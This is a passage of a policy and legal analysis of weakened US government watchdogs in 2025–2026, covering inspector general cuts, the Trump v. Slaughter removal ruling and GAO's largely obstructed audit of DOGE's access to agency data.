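Using federal personnel data, Pasternak calculates that inspector general offices lost about 12% of their staff between 2024 and 2026. The Treasury office fell from 224 to 156 (30%), the Labor office from 315 to 258 (18%) and the Justice office from 574 to 500 (13%). The whole executive branch was shrinking in this period, so these figures alone do not show that the administration singled out inspectors general. But an office that loses 30% of its staff will audit less, whatever the reason for the cuts.

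An early analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that some IGs published far fewer reports than usual in the six months to March 2026. The shared website for IG reports was offline for part of that time, which might account for some of the fall. Counting reports also gives minor and major reviews equal weight. Still, one would expect output to fall after the loss of so many staff.

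The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has restricted its IG in a way that matters more for AI administration. On 2 March 2026 Joseph Cuffari, the department's IG, told Congress that officials had "systematically obstructed" his work and had denied or revoked his office's access to at least eight databases, including ones used for immigration enforcement, border screening and airline passenger checks. He said one refusal was delaying a criminal investigation with national security implications.

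An auditor can audit almost nothing at an agency that makes its decisions in databases the auditor can't open. In February the department's general counsel had also asked for a list of Cuffari's ongoing work and suggested that the Secretary could shut down investigations.

### The attempt to defund CIGIE

The White House budget office withheld CIGIE's money in September 2025. CIGIE trains investigators, provides shared tools for analysing data and hosts the websites of nearly 30 IG offices. A spokesman said that IGs had become "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public", according to CBS News' *Trump administration to defund federal watchdog council*, but he did not name any IGs or identify any lies.

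Grassley and Susan Collins, Republican senators, demanded an explanation, and the budget office released money in November. This was one of the few times that pressure from the president's party clearly worked. The senators were defending money that Congress had appropriated, which is probably easier than defending individual inspectors general whom most voters have never heard of.

In July 2026 House Republicans advanced a bill out of committee that would abolish CIGIE, the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act (H.R. 9725). It would still need to pass both chambers to become law. Supporters point to a GAO report which found that CIGIE's Integrity Committee, which handles complaints against IGs, often failed to follow its own procedures. That is a good reason to fix the committee but a weaker one to abolish the whole council, which also organises training and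 peer reviews. Mason has meanwhile become CIGIE's chair, so the administration may be able to gain influence over the council without abolishing it.

### Why some investigations went ahead

IGs still investigate senior officials. Steven Stebbins, a career official who was acting IG at the Defense Department before Moring, completed a very critical report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss a military operation. Stebbins did so even though Hegseth had promised months earlier to overhaul what he called a "weaponized" IG process.

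Cuffari investigated a $220 million advertising campaign on deportations under Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, and Trump later dismissed her in connection with it. At Labor, Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman whom Trump had nominated as IG, investigated allegations against Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer, including that she committed travel fraud and improperly steered grants. Her chief of staff and his deputy resigned. The investigation was still open when Executive Functions described it in 2026.

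Executive Functions suggests two explanations. Stebbins was acting on a request from the leaders of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which made him harder to stop, and the Signal affair was difficult for anyone to defend. Cuffari's inquiry may have suited a White House that already wanted Noem gone. Neither explanation fits D'Esposito's case, because Chavez-DeRemer still appeared to be in Trump's favour.

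All three investigations concerned a cabinet secretary's personal conduct or spending, while the inquiries that IGs froze or declined concerned boat strikes and FBI dismissals, which were closer to the president's own programme. Martin lost his post after his office criticised the effects of the foreign aid freeze, and Rocque lost hers after telling Congress that the Education Department was obstructing her office's review of its staff cuts. Both the freeze and the cuts were the president's policies. An IG loyal to the president has no particular reason to protect a secretary, and may even be useful to a White House that wants to keep its secretaries in line. IGs may therefore still be able to check the president's subordinates but be much less able to check the president, though with so few cases this is only a plausible guess.

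### Proposed repairs

The most obvious fix is to let presidents remove inspectors general only for cause, perhaps with a fixed term as well. A fixed term alone would not help much, since Trump removed Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower cases, before his five-year term ended. The Congressional Research Service notes that fixed terms and for-cause rules might also leave more posts vacant for longer.

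A rule allowing IGs to be removed only for cause would now have to be constitutional under *Slaughter*. The law professor Fernando Laguarda has argued that another Supreme Court decision, which temporarily blocked Trump from removing Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, leaves room to protect IGs. Mark Greenblatt, the former Interior Department IG, has cited this argument, but the decision is a weak basis for a statute because it was temporary and concerned the central bank.

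Greenblatt also suggested automatically cutting an agency's budget if the president improperly dismisses its IG. He acknowledged in Government Executive's *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* that a president who wanted to shrink the agency could then do so by firing its IG.

Just Security argues for moving IGs into the legislative branch, alongside GAO. Much of the work of IGs is telling Congress how agencies carry out the law, and Congress took government auditing away from the Treasury in 1921 because it did not want the executive to audit itself. The move would have two large drawbacks. IGs can now search their agency's computer systems directly, while an outside auditor usually has to ask for records and wait. IGs would probably also lose their powers to make arrests and conduct searches, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom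 Congress can remove may not exercise executive powers. Cuffari's experience makes the first drawback look somewhat smaller, since an agency can evidently shut out its own IG too.

The proposals for CIGIE are more modest. Allison Lerner, who once led the council, wants Congress to fund it directly instead of through contributions from each IG's office, partly because IGs who dislike CIGIE might stop contributing. But direct funding would not have prevented the 2025 dispute, in which the budget office refused to release money that Congress had already approved.

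Greenblatt wants Congress to write CIGIE's vetting of inspector general candidates into law. CIGIE's panel no longer gives its views on presidential nominees. Even if it did, the Senate could ignore those views, as it largely ignored the nominees' ties to the administration.

Lerner would also move the Integrity Committee's work to the Office of Special Counsel, so that IGs no longer judge one another. Greenblatt agrees that the work should leave CIGIE, but warns that a partisan could lead the Office of Special Counsel. This is a serious objection, since Trump has already removed one special counsel early.

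Another bill, the Fraud Prevention and Accountability Act (H.R. 8312), has been introduced in the current Congress. It would extend the data analysis that IGs developed to police pandemic spending to more programmes and move it to a permanent office in the Treasury. This might catch more fraud, but it would give the IGs' best analytical tools to a department they are supposed to audit.

Congress could do a good deal to support IGs without passing new protections for them. It once used funding for the Commerce Department's general counsel to make the department hand over records to its IG. It could do the same at Homeland Security, and senators could refuse to confirm an IG who has just worked for the person he would investigate. Executive Functions puts much of the blame for the weakening of IGs on the Senate, which confirmed Moring and other nominees in a single vote.

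## Trump v. Slaughter and the removal of independent commissioners

Members of many independent commissions had stronger protection than IGs, because a president could remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. Trump began ignoring those limits a week after he returned to office. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not impose such limits on the removal of Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners.

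Trump v. Slaughter concerned the FTC, which mostly polices private firms rather than the government, but the Court's reasoning extends to offices that protect whistleblowers and hear the appeals of dismissed civil servants. Trump had already removed the heads or members of several of these offices.

### Who lost their posts

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Trump has dismissed dozens of commissioners who had for-cause protection, and members of at least eight agencies sued. The table covers the FTC, the labour board and the four offices that most directly check the government. The statutes for two of those four offices set a fixed term but did not mention removal.

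| Date (2025) | Official | Office | Limit on removal in the statute | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten, Travis LeBlanc | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | None stated; six-year terms | One member left and no quorum for the rest of the year |
| 27 January | Gwynne Wilcox | National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) | Neglect of duty or malfeasance, after notice and a hearing | No quorum until the Senate confirmed new members in December, apart from short periods when courts reinstated her |
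| 7 February | Hampton Dellinger | Office of Special Counsel | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | Acting heads for the rest of the year |
| 10 February | David Huitema | Office of Government Ethics | None stated; five-year term | Acting heads for the rest of the year |
| 10 February | Cathy Harris | Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | No quorum from April to October |
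| 18 March | Rebecca Slaughter, Alvaro Bedoya | FTC | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | The commission kept working, with Republican members only |

The privacy board reviews whether counterterrorism programmes, including the National Security Agency's surveillance, respect civil liberties. It cannot stop a programme, so its influence depends on its reports. Without three members it could not open new reviews or adopt reports as a board, though its staff could finish some work under way.

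The Office of Special Counsel investigates reprisals against whistleblowers and other abuses of federal staff, and brings cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which decides them. In March 2025, at Special Counsel Dellinger's request, board member Harris ordered the Agriculture Department to reinstate for 45 days more than 5,000 recently hired employees it had dismissed. Dellinger dropped his lawsuit the next day, after an appeals court let Trump remove him while the case continued. By mid-April the MSPB had one member, and the special counsel's office was dropping complaints from other dismissed new employees.

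Trump then put a serving cabinet member in charge of both the special counsel's office and the ethics office, first Doug Collins, the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, and later Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. Career staff continued the routine work, but a cabinet member is a very poor choice to run the office that oversees cabinet members' conflicts of interest.

A government can paralyse a board without dismissing anyone, by leaving seats vacant. The MSPB's six months without a quorum were short compared with its previous gap, which lasted from 2017 to 2022 because nobody filled the vacant seats.

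### From Myers to the emergency orders

The Constitution describes how to appoint officers but mentions only impeachment as a way to remove them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court considered a law requiring the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss a postmaster. President Woodrow Wilson had dismissed the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without that consent. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, struck the law down, writing that presidents must be able to remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible". The case itself concerned the Senate's veto, and the law did not limit the president to stated causes.

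*Humphrey's Executor* (1935) concerned a law that allowed the president to remove FTC commissioners only for stated causes. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who opposed his policies, without alleging misconduct. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for his back pay and won unanimously. The Court reasoned that the FTC did not exercise executive power because its work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Congress later created many more agencies with the same protection.

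The Court later abandoned that reasoning but kept the result. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it upheld removal protection for an independent counsel who investigated senior officials, but acknowledged that the FTC's powers in 1935 would now be considered partly executive. In *Seila Law* (2020), it struck down removal protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It left two exceptions to removal at will, one for expert commissions without substantial executive power and one for "inferior officers" (those who work under a more senior officer) who had limited duties and made no policy.

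In May 2025 the Court let Trump keep Wilcox and Harris out of office while their lawsuits continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the justices thought that their boards probably exercised "considerable executive power", and that leaving a removed officer in charge would do more harm than keeping out someone the president had wrongly dismissed. By contrast, the Court called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

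Slaughter's case followed the same course. Lower courts reinstated her because *Humphrey's* was still the law, but on 8 September 2025 Chief Justice John Roberts let Trump remove her for the time being (Fortune, 2025). The full Court later extended that order and took the case before the appeals court had decided it. These orders were temporary, but a watchdog that eventually wins still cannot recover the months in which it was unable to act.

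### The majority's case

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president must be able to remove Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners at will. Roberts's opinion starts from the constitutional text, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. A president cannot carry out every law alone, so officers use his power to do it for him. Roberts argues that if the president cannot dismiss them, he is not really responsible for what they do, and voters who object have no one to hold accountable. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, and Roberts counts all of this as executing the law.

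He adds that the First Congress settled the matter in 1789, when it created the first departments on the assumption that the president could remove their heads. He also notes that Slaughter did not defend the original reasoning of *Humphrey's*. This criticism is fair, because hardly anyone now believes that an agency that can sue for billions of dollars has no executive power.

Having a single president doesn't imply that he must have unlimited power to remove officials. Under a for-cause rule, he can still dismiss a commissioner for corruption or for doing no work, but not for disagreeing with him. The rule does make it less clear who is responsible for policy, which is a serious drawback when an agency sets policy for much of the economy.

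The argument is weaker for a watchdog. Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton on what voters need to control their rulers, including the chance to discover misconduct "with facility and clearness". Auditors and investigators help voters discover it, and are less likely to do so if the people they would embarrass can dismiss them. So accountability to voters, Roberts's main value, is arguably a reason to protect some officials from the president. The Court did not have to consider this, because the FTC is mainly a regulator.

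### The dissent's case

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution contains no general removal power for Congress to infringe. Congress creates the offices, and the Senate shares in the appointments. The Take Care Clause requires the president to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed, and she saw no sign that it also gave him unlimited power. Sotomayor also noted that Hamilton, who wanted a single strong executive, once wrote that the Senate would have to consent to removals.

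She argued that Congress was debating in 1789 whether the Senate had to agree to a removal. No version of the bill addressed whether Congress could limit a president's reasons for removing an official. Her reading seems better than Roberts's, although he can cite an 1833 footnote by Justice Joseph Story that reads the vote more broadly. She also pointed out that Congress has created commissions with for-cause protection since 1887, and that presidents of both parties have signed the laws. Roberts answered that the Court had struck down a popular practice before, in 1983, when nearly 300 statutory provisions let Congress veto executive actions.

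Sotomayor has more trouble defining the limit on Congress's power to restrict removal. Slaughter's lawyers had suggested that courts ask whether a restriction was reasonable, and Roberts objected that Congress could then take over the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor prefers the Court's earlier test of whether a restriction kept the president from performing his constitutional duties. That test is also vague, but Congress never gave an attorney general for-cause protection in the 91 years after *Humphrey's*, so Roberts's fear looks exaggerated.

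Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried that presidents will now control the commissions' power to make rules and judge disputes, which Congress granted partly because presidents would not control it. Agencies can still judge disputes in-house, he wrote, "but now the house is white". Congress could take the powers back, but a president would probably veto the bill, and overriding the veto would require two-thirds of both houses.

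### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook* by 5–4. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The government did not dispute that Congress could require cause for removal, but argued that the allegations were sufficient cause. Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by the three dissenters from *Slaughter* and Justice Brett Kavanaugh.

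As the Congressional Research Service explains, the majority upheld the protection because it sees the Federal Reserve as a descendant of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Those banks, founded in 1791 and 1816, managed the currency largely outside presidential control. The Court also held that Trump should have given Cook notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that a court may keep a governor in office while her case continues. It did not decide whether the alleged fraud would justify removing her.

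The two rulings are hard to reconcile. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, wrote of a "serious tension" between them. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the Court left unclear how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise while its governors are protected from removal. The economic stakes may also have mattered. The majority said that leaving the question open would "sow doubt" about one of the world's most important financial institutions, a concern that does not apply to the ethics office.

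The best historical example for a watchdog making the same argument is probably the Comptroller of the Treasury, an office that the First Congress created to settle the government's accounts. Sotomayor cites President Thomas Jefferson's statement that he had no right to interfere in the comptroller's work. James Madison thought there might be strong reasons for such an officer not to serve at the president's pleasure. But Roberts points out that Madison proposed a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President". This history suggests a tradition of leaving auditors alone, which is weaker than a legal bar on removing them.

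### What follows for watchdogs

The Court held only that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will. Its reasoning almost certainly covers other commissions that make rules for private firms, sue them or judge their cases. The consequences for watchdog offices have to be inferred, and the strength of that inference depends on what the office does.

Offices that judge or prosecute are the most vulnerable to removals. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) can order an agency to reinstate someone, and the Court had already said in 2025 that the board probably exercised considerable executive power. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court allowed removals at the MSPB and the National Labor Relations Board in December 2025, when *Humphrey's* was still good law. The day after *Slaughter*,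 the justices declined to hear a former MSPB member's appeal. That refusal leaves the appeals court's decision in place but is not a ruling on the merits.

The Office of Special Counsel is only slightly better placed. In *Seila Law* the Court said that the office does not bind private parties, and in *Slaughter* Roberts defined executive power partly as carrying out Congress's instructions "against private parties". A future special counsel could therefore argue that policing the government's own staff is different. That argument is weak for an official who brings cases and seeks to have employees disciplined, especially one who runs the office alone.

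**Offices that only investigate and report** have a better argument. The Supreme Court said Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", so long as it does not foist them on the president. Roberts also cited an older decision that separates the power to sue from powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate. Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join the part of the opinion containing that citation, so that part has five votes. Elsewhere, Roberts calls investigative powers "quintessentially executive". The two passages are consistent if an investigation's purpose determines whether it is executive. Gathering evidence to prosecute a company would then be executive, but gathering facts for a report to Congress might not be. The Court did not say this, and it expressly declined to define the limits of executive power.

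The privacy board reviews and advises, which helps its case for protection from removal, but Congress placed it inside the executive branch and gave its members no explicit protection. To make the board independent again, Congress would have to write that protection into the statute and probably have the board work for Congress alone. The ethics office has an even weaker case because it writes binding rules for executive branch employees. Its statute does not limit removal, so Trump could probably have dismissed Huitema lawfully even under *Humphrey's*.

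The ruling changes little for inspectors general right away, since presidents could already remove most of them at will. It mainly affects attempts to give them more protection. A law allowing their removal only for cause might survive if courts treated them as inferior officers with limited duties, on the grounds that they work under an agency head and make no policy. The Congressional Research Service says *Slaughter* left open questions about the removal of inferior officers, though it thinks the opinion's broad language puts the older cases in doubt.

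The 30-day notice rule is also less secure. Roberts compares the removal power to the pardon power, which Congress cannot modify or diminish, and the government will surely quote that comparison if a court considers whether the rule is constitutional.

The Postal Service's IG looks more exposed. She has for-cause protection, and so do the postal governors who can remove her. The Court rejected a similar double layer of protection at an accounting regulator in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010).

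The ruling could eventually affect the people who do the audits. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that parts of the majority opinion were "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Court did not decide whether he has that control, and ordinary civil servants keep their statutory protection for now. But an auditor who believes she lost her job over an unwelcome finding would normally appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), and the president can now apparently dismiss its members.

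### What Congress can still require

When the Court finds a removal limit unconstitutional, it usually strikes down only that limit and leaves the rest of the statute in force. The agencies therefore keep their duties, fixed terms and obligations to report to Congress, though some of these rules will have less effect than before.

*Slaughter* did not change the rule that no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners may belong to one party, but the law does not require a president to fill the other seats. Trump removed the Democrats and left their seats empty, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). That left no minority commissioner to publish dissents or tell Congress what was happening inside the agency.

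The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one member from the minority party, before a commission acts. This might work for a regulator, because a president who wants new rules would need a functioning commission. It is likely to backfire for a watchdog, because a president who dislikes the privacy board's reports loses nothing when the board has too few members to adopt them. Watchdog boards would do better with rules that let the remaining members, or the senior career official, continue investigating and publishing when seats are empty.

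Senate confirmation also survives, and senators can reject a nominee who seems unlikely to be independent. They have less influence when the president relies on acting heads, as he did at the ethics office and the Office of Special Counsel. Congress could tighten the rules on who may serve as acting heads of those offices, as it did for IGs in 2022. It still controls appropriations, although the CIGIE dispute showed that the White House might withhold money meant for a watchdog.

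A watchdog is probably safest outside the executive branch. *Slaughter* concerns officers who exercise the president's power, and the Court explicitly allowed Congress to have independent agencies of its own. The Court has not decided which existing offices qualify. In *Perlmutter v. Blanche*, it let the Register of Copyrights, who works at the Library of Congress, stay in her post while she challenged her dismissal, but said this was not a ruling on the merits.

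## The Government Accountability Office and the audit of DOGE's data access

GAO is outside the executive branch, and the president cannot dismiss its head. In May 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the group Trump had set up to cut spending and modernise government software, tried to place a team at GAO. GAO refused and told its staff in an email, "We are not subject to DOGE or executive orders" (Washington Examiner, *Government Accountability Office rejects DOGE effort to target government watchdog*).

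But GAO needs records from the agencies it audits. In March 2025 it began trying to find out what DOGE staff could do with the government's data, and most of the agencies it asked gave partial answers or none.

### An auditor the president cannot dismiss

The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term and so does not need to seek reappointment. The law allows removal only by impeachment or by a joint resolution of Congress based on permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or other seriously immoral conduct. A joint resolution also needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. David Walker, who held the post from 1998 to 2008, says in Marketplace's *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office* that no Comptroller General has ever lost the job this way. When the post is vacant,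 a GAO official takes over, so the president cannot install his own acting head the way Trump did at the Office of Government Ethics.

Congress's role in removing the Comptroller General limits what GAO may do. A federal deficit-reduction law required the Comptroller General to work out cuts, programme by programme, if the deficit was too large, and required the president to order them. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement by 7–2. It reasoned that deciding how a law applies and telling the president to act on it is executive work, which Congress cannot give to an officer it can remove. Justice Byron White objected that the removal power was no real threat, since Congress had never used it and would normally need the president's agreement. He was probably right about how the power worked in practice, but the majority thought its mere existence made the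 Comptroller General subservient to Congress.

If GAO's auditors found that a DOGE employee could alter payment records without permission, they could tell the Treasury and Congress but could not close the employee's account.

### What the six agencies supplied

Trump's order of 20 January 2025 required agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all unclassified records, software and computer systems. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on 29 September, examined which systems DOGE teams at six agencies could use, whether the agencies had applied their own security controls to the teams, and whether the teams had followed the rules. The six were the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Department of Education, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the Department of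 Veterans Affairs (VA).

| Agency | What it supplied on access | What it supplied on security controls |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Various levels of access to eight systems | Six team members had a privacy briefing and four completed security training |
| Education | Two of six team members had access, but not how much | IT rules signed by five of the six |
| SEC | Partial information | Two members took awareness training; one background check was under way and another dated from 2017 |
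| NOAA | Partial information | Nothing |
| SBA | Nothing | Nothing |
| VA | Nothing | Nothing |

The first four agencies reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, which held personal data and managed contracts, grants, staff and finances. The VA gave GAO no information, although its Secretary had said publicly in February 2025 that DOGE representatives were reviewing the department's contracts.

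Some of the gaps look trivial. GAO's *DOGE*, the web summary of the audit, describes repeated requests to Education for the sixth team member's signed rules, and to the SEC for confirmation that the 2017 background check had ended favourably. The more important gap was in permissions, because a list of systems does not show whether someone could only read a contract database or could also change it, and GAO could not establish this from what the agencies supplied.

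The CFPB and the SEC said they found no security or privacy incidents involving their DOGE teams. MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that GAO could not verify this because neither agency gave it access to the systems that track incidents and user activity.

### The agencies' reasons for refusing

NOAA's general counsel told GAO it had no authority to conduct an audit at the request of a ranking member, the senior member of a committee's minority party. The requests for this audit came from Democratic ranking members and five other Democratic lawmakers, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026). NOAA was one of two agencies that disputed GAO's authority to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

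NOAA's argument has some basis in the statute, which requires GAO to act on requests from a committee, and a ranking member is not a committee. But the statute also lets the Comptroller General start an evaluation on his own initiative, so it is hard to see why it matters who suggested this one. If NOAA were right, a president whose party controlled both houses could avoid unwelcome audits as long as his party did not ask for any.

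The CFPB, the Education Department and the SEC cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding records from GAO. GAO replied that it had routinely obtained such material in earlier cybersecurity audits and must keep it as confidential as the agency does. An agency in litigation may reasonably worry about giving GAO one set of documents and a court another, but beSpacific's *Agencies won’t hand over records for investigation into how DOGE accessed data* reports that GAO offered the health department several ways around that problem. A department lawyer answered about two hours later that its "position has not changed" and that it wanted to close the matter.

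The CFPB also called the audit a "fishing expedition" that placed an undue burden on its operations. The 18-month audit probably was a burden, but the agency should be able to show easily that a handful of people had completed their security training.

### What GAO could conclude

GAO concluded that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the six agencies had protected their data. It did not determine whether DOGE staff had misused data there. Refusing to hand over records is weak evidence of wrongdoing, especially when agencies refuse so often. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), for example, did not respond to a separate audit that covered its staff cuts and cancelled contracts.

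GAO could report much more where an agency cooperated. At the Treasury bureau that makes the government's payments, GAO tested 14 security controls and found that the bureau had fully implemented five of them. The DOGE team had broad access to three payment systems, and one member had failed to secure information properly. GAO made six recommendations in April 2026, and the bureau had carried out none of them by September.

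GAO also reported in April that it had found no evidence of DOGE staff using the National Labor Relations Board's systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. This finding is only partly reassuring because, as GAO notes, a whistleblower had alleged unlawful access by a team that arrived in March, before that period began. The Daily Herald explains that GAO did not want to overlap with the board's inspector general, who was investigating the allegation.

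Auditors can sometimes work around a refusal. When DOGE did not respond to questions about its claimed savings, GAO checked the claims against public spending databases and interviewed agency officials. For the HUD audit, it consulted 20 outside organisations, almost all of which reported reduced services, delays or disruption, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services*. HUD is also introducing an AI tool to review every spending choice its grant recipients make. Recipients could tell an auditor if the tool delayed their money, but not how it scores them. GAO has audited AI at the tax agency and the Pentagon, and that work also depends on access to records.

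The White House was no more forthcoming than the agencies. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a separate August report, counts 206 DOGE personnel who held posts in the president's office over about a year. According to NOTUS's *Congress' Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*, the White House said DOGE employees had received training on ethics and record-keeping but would not supply the documents to prove it.

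### Why GAO rarely sues for records

GAO can go to court when an agency refuses to provide records. The Comptroller General must first send the agency's head a written demand, which allows 20 days for a response. If the agency still withholds the records, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the president, the White House budget office, the Attorney General and Congress. After another 20 days, he can ask a federal court in Washington to order the agency to release the records.

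These deadlines are short compared with an 18-month audit, but GAO cannot sue for certain intelligence records. For some others, including internal deliberations and law enforcement files, the president or the budget director can block a suit by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. The budget director, Russell Vought, has said that GAO "shouldn't exist".

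GAO's best-known lawsuit for records also failed. In 2002 Walker, as Comptroller General, sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of meetings about energy policy. A federal judge dismissed the case because GAO had not suffered the kind of injury that allows someone to sue, and Walker did not appeal. In 2017 Congress passed a law affirming GAO's power to sue for records. That probably helps, but a statute cannot remove the constitutional requirement of an injury. GAO also relies on agencies' cooperation for hundreds of audits a year, so it has good reason to avoid antagonizing an agency that is slow to provide records.

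GAO also faced delays under Joe Biden. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* cites GAO's 2024 complaint about regular delays at the Education Department. It also quotes Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, telling senators in December 2025 that the White House budget office no longer met with GAO as it used to.

GAO can also turn to Congress, but the ranking members who requested the DOGE audit could not issue subpoenas on their own, and the Republican majority had little interest in helping. "The GAO has no authority," said John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, in Raw Story's *Republicans emboldened by DOGE to undercut nonpartisan accounting agency*. When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, the same lawmakers could chair the committees and subpoena the records themselves, which would make NOAA's objection to ranking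 members irrelevant.

### The impoundment findings

GAO's other dispute with the administration concerns impoundment, which means withholding money that Congress has told the government to spend. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel spending must send Congress a special message, and can then withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money. GAO reviews these messages, as in its *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, published the same day as the DOGE audit.

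By December 2026 GAO had found 12 violations by Trump's budget office, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026). Some of the dispute is about "pocket rescissions", in which the president sends his message so late in the financial year that the money expires before the 45 days end. Trump used one in September 2026 to cancel about $810 million, and GAO found it unlawful.

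Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, writes in The Contrarian that the White House ignores these findings on the grounds that a legislative agency cannot bind it. GAO's opinions are not court orders and do not bind the White House, but the duty to spend the money comes from the statute.

The administration also says GAO is biased. RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026) quotes Vought calling it "hyper partisan" and saying its legal views depend on whether a Democrat is president. American Banker's *CFPB calls GAO funding probe 'political' and 'weaponized'* describes a letter in which an official named Paoletta rejected another impoundment inquiry as "weaponization" of the act. The critics' best example is probably GAO's 2021 decision that Biden's pause in border wall spending was a lawful delay, but Stier points out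 that GAO also found spending violations under Biden.

The Comptroller General can sue to make the government release impounded money, but must first notify Congress and wait 25 days of its session. GAO has sued only once, in 1975 over housing funds, and the administration released the money before the court ruled. A new suit would be risky because, under *Bowsher*, a court could hold that suing to enforce a spending law is executive work that GAO may not do. *Slaughter* makes that argument easier. If GAO lost, presidents would no longer have to fear such a suit.

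GAO's caution is understandable, but its threat to sue loses force if it never carries it out. GAO may be the only body able to sue over withheld funds, since the Supreme Court suggested in a September 2025 emergency order that the act probably prevents aid groups from doing so. Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally* reports that GAO had still not sued by November 2026, although some members of both parties supported a suit. The Comptroller General decides whether to sue, which is one reason the choice of the next one matters.

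### The fight over the next Comptroller General

Dodaro's term ended in late December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, a GAO veteran, became acting Comptroller General. In January, *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield* (Lawrence, 2026) described the vacancy as a chance for Congress to reassert itself or retreat further.

By law, a commission of ten congressional leaders, at present six Republicans and four Democrats, recommends at least three people to the president, who then nominates someone for a Senate vote. The commission never met. After Republicans lost the midterm elections in November 2026, Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, asked the commission's members to send him names. The Democrats said he gave them less than 24 hours. The six Republicans submitted three names. On 16 November, Trump nominated one of the three, Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy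 for management at the budget office (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*).

Walker calls this process "illegal", and he and Dodaro argue that the law requires the commission to draw up the list jointly. Ueland's defenders reply that the president has the power to appoint and that the statute does not require the parties to agree. According to PJ Media, Paul says the Democrats had a year and "submitted no names".

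The defenders are right that Democrats had no veto, since Republicans held six of the ten seats and could presumably have held a meeting and outvoted them. But it is not clear that six members each sending in a name counts as a recommendation by the commission. Paul's complaint about the lost year is also rather weak, because Republican leaders had not called a meeting either. James Lankford, a Republican senator, said the White House seemed to have followed the letter of the law but was less sure about its spirit.

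The objection to Ueland himself is that he would be auditing his own work, because he oversaw the dismantling of USAID, which GAO is investigating. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury* cites a count of about two dozen open GAO inquiries into the administration's spending. John Roth, a former inspector general, compared the nomination to a coach becoming the referee mid-game.

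At his hearing on 19 November, Ueland said he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody", and that he and Vought had barely discussed the job. He presented his budget experience as an advantage and gave GAO a "medium" grade, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*. This is plausible for his experience, since someone who knows how the budget office works may know where to look. He disagreed with Vought about whether GAO should exist, and promised to ask GAO's lawyers which cases he should stay out of.

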